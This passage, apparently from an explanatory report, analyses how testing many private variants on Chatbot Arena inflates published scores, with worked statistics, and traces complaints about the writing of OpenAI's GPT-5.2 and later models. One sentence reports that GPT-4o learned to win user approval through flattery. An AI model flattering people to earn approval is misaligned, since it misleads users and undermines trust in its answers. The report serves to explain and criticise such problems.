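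### Testing 27 variants in private

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on Arena in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. Another 16 on the leaderboard for images brought the total to 43. Google had tested ten varients between January and March, and the researchers found no variants from academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants and publish only one score. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

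Publishing the best of several scores inflates a rank because each score depends partly on luck. For a model that meets evenly matched opponents, the standard error of an Arena score after $n$ votes is roughly

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

points, leaving out ties and any uncertainty about the opponents. After 2,000 votes, this is 7.8 points. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, the best score is on average two standard errors above the true one, or about 15.5 points too high. Arena can reduce the error by collecting fresh votes on the winner. If it counts the old and new votes together, doubling the total halves the excess:

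| Identical variants | Average excess after 2,000 votes each | After 2,000 more votes for the winner | After 18,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 15.5 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 17.5 | 8.7 | 1.7 |

The researchers tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the scores don't differ substantially because their margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. That is correct, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. But the reply doesn't address the criticism that a developer could publish the higher score and withhold the lower one.

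The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in one place that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. These figures are inconsistent, since testing more variants should raise the best score further. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that the spread determines the result. Arena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. The formula above gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes only from luck. Even 11 points can matter near the top of the table, where first and second place may be only 15 points apart.

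Real variants also differ in how much voters like them, so the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck, as with the best of 16 responses. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each measured score has a standard error of 8, the highest of 27 measured scores is expected to be about 43 points above the average. True differences account for 400/464, or 86%, of the variance in measured scores, so about 37 of those points are a real gain in popularity and six are luck.

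Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best variant. New votes will remove the six points that came from luck, and the other 37 will remain because voters do prefer that variant. But the developer has still selected it for whatever wins votes, including length and enthusiasm. A competitor with equally good models but only one entry can't make that selection. Willison made a similar objection to Arena's first response, arguing that letting companies pick the best of dozens of scores and hide the others encourages them to game the leaderboard.

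Arena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many variants as its system can handle. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year, two to three times as many as labs such as OpenAI or xAI. It also promised to state this policy more explicitly. Arena said that if a developer tests more than ten variants in parallel, it will mark the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. By the calculation in the table, half of the excess would remain unless Arena also discards the earlier votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends limiting developers to perhaps three variants at a time and publishing every variant's score, which would let readers estimate the effect of luck themselves.

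Developers who test models on Arena also receive users' prompts. To see whether training on such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data beat Llama 3.1 8B on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. The copy trained on 70% Arena data won on 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test (65.9% versus 66.5%). Arena replied that a model judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have preferred the model trained on Arena data.

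### GPT-5.2: writing as a low priority

At a meeting with developers on 26 January 2026, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that it sometimes neglects one thing when it focuses on another. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

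The launch announcements had reflected these priorities. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. Its announcement of GPT-5.2 emphasised spreadsheets, presentations and code, and mentioned writing only briefly.

On Altman's account, GPT-5.2 wrote poorly because OpenAI gave writing too little attention while it worked on other qualities. GPT-4o failed for a different reason: OpenAI rewarded users' approval, which correlates with good responses, and the model learned to earn approval by flattery. Stopping training earlier can limit this kind of over-optimisation, but it can't improve writing that nobody has worked on.

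Altman's account leaves open whether training for code and reasoning damaged the prose directly or OpenAI skipped work that had kept earlier models readable. He gave no measurements of the decline, and the evidence consists mainly of users' complaints. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, for example, Wilkins quotes the blogger Mehul Gupta on the model's "flatter tone". People who were happy with GPT-5.2's writing had less reason to post about it. A blind comparison of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 on the same prompts would show how widespread the preference for GPT-4.5's writing was, and whether general readers shared it with trained writers.

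In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a new version of ChatGPT's standard model. The company said the update addressed tone, relevance and conversational flow in response to user feedback. Thurrott's *ChatGPT New GPT-5.3 Instant Model Aims to Improve “Everyday Usability”* quotes OpenAI as admitting that such problems "don’t always show up in benchmarks". The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that false statements fell by up to 26.8% when the model searches the web and 19.7% when it doesn't. For style, it reports only OpenAI's claim that the writing feels less robotic and preachy.

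OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, followed in September. On OpenAI's launch page, a customer who uses the model for software testing praises its writing, computer use and understanding of code. Sudowrite, which sells a writing tool, says in its announcement *New AI Model* (2026) that Astra's prose was "a bit more human than prior GPTs" in early tests. The company adds that it still has a lot to learn about how the model handles long fiction. Neither comment compares Astra with GPT-4.5, the model Altman had promised to surpass.
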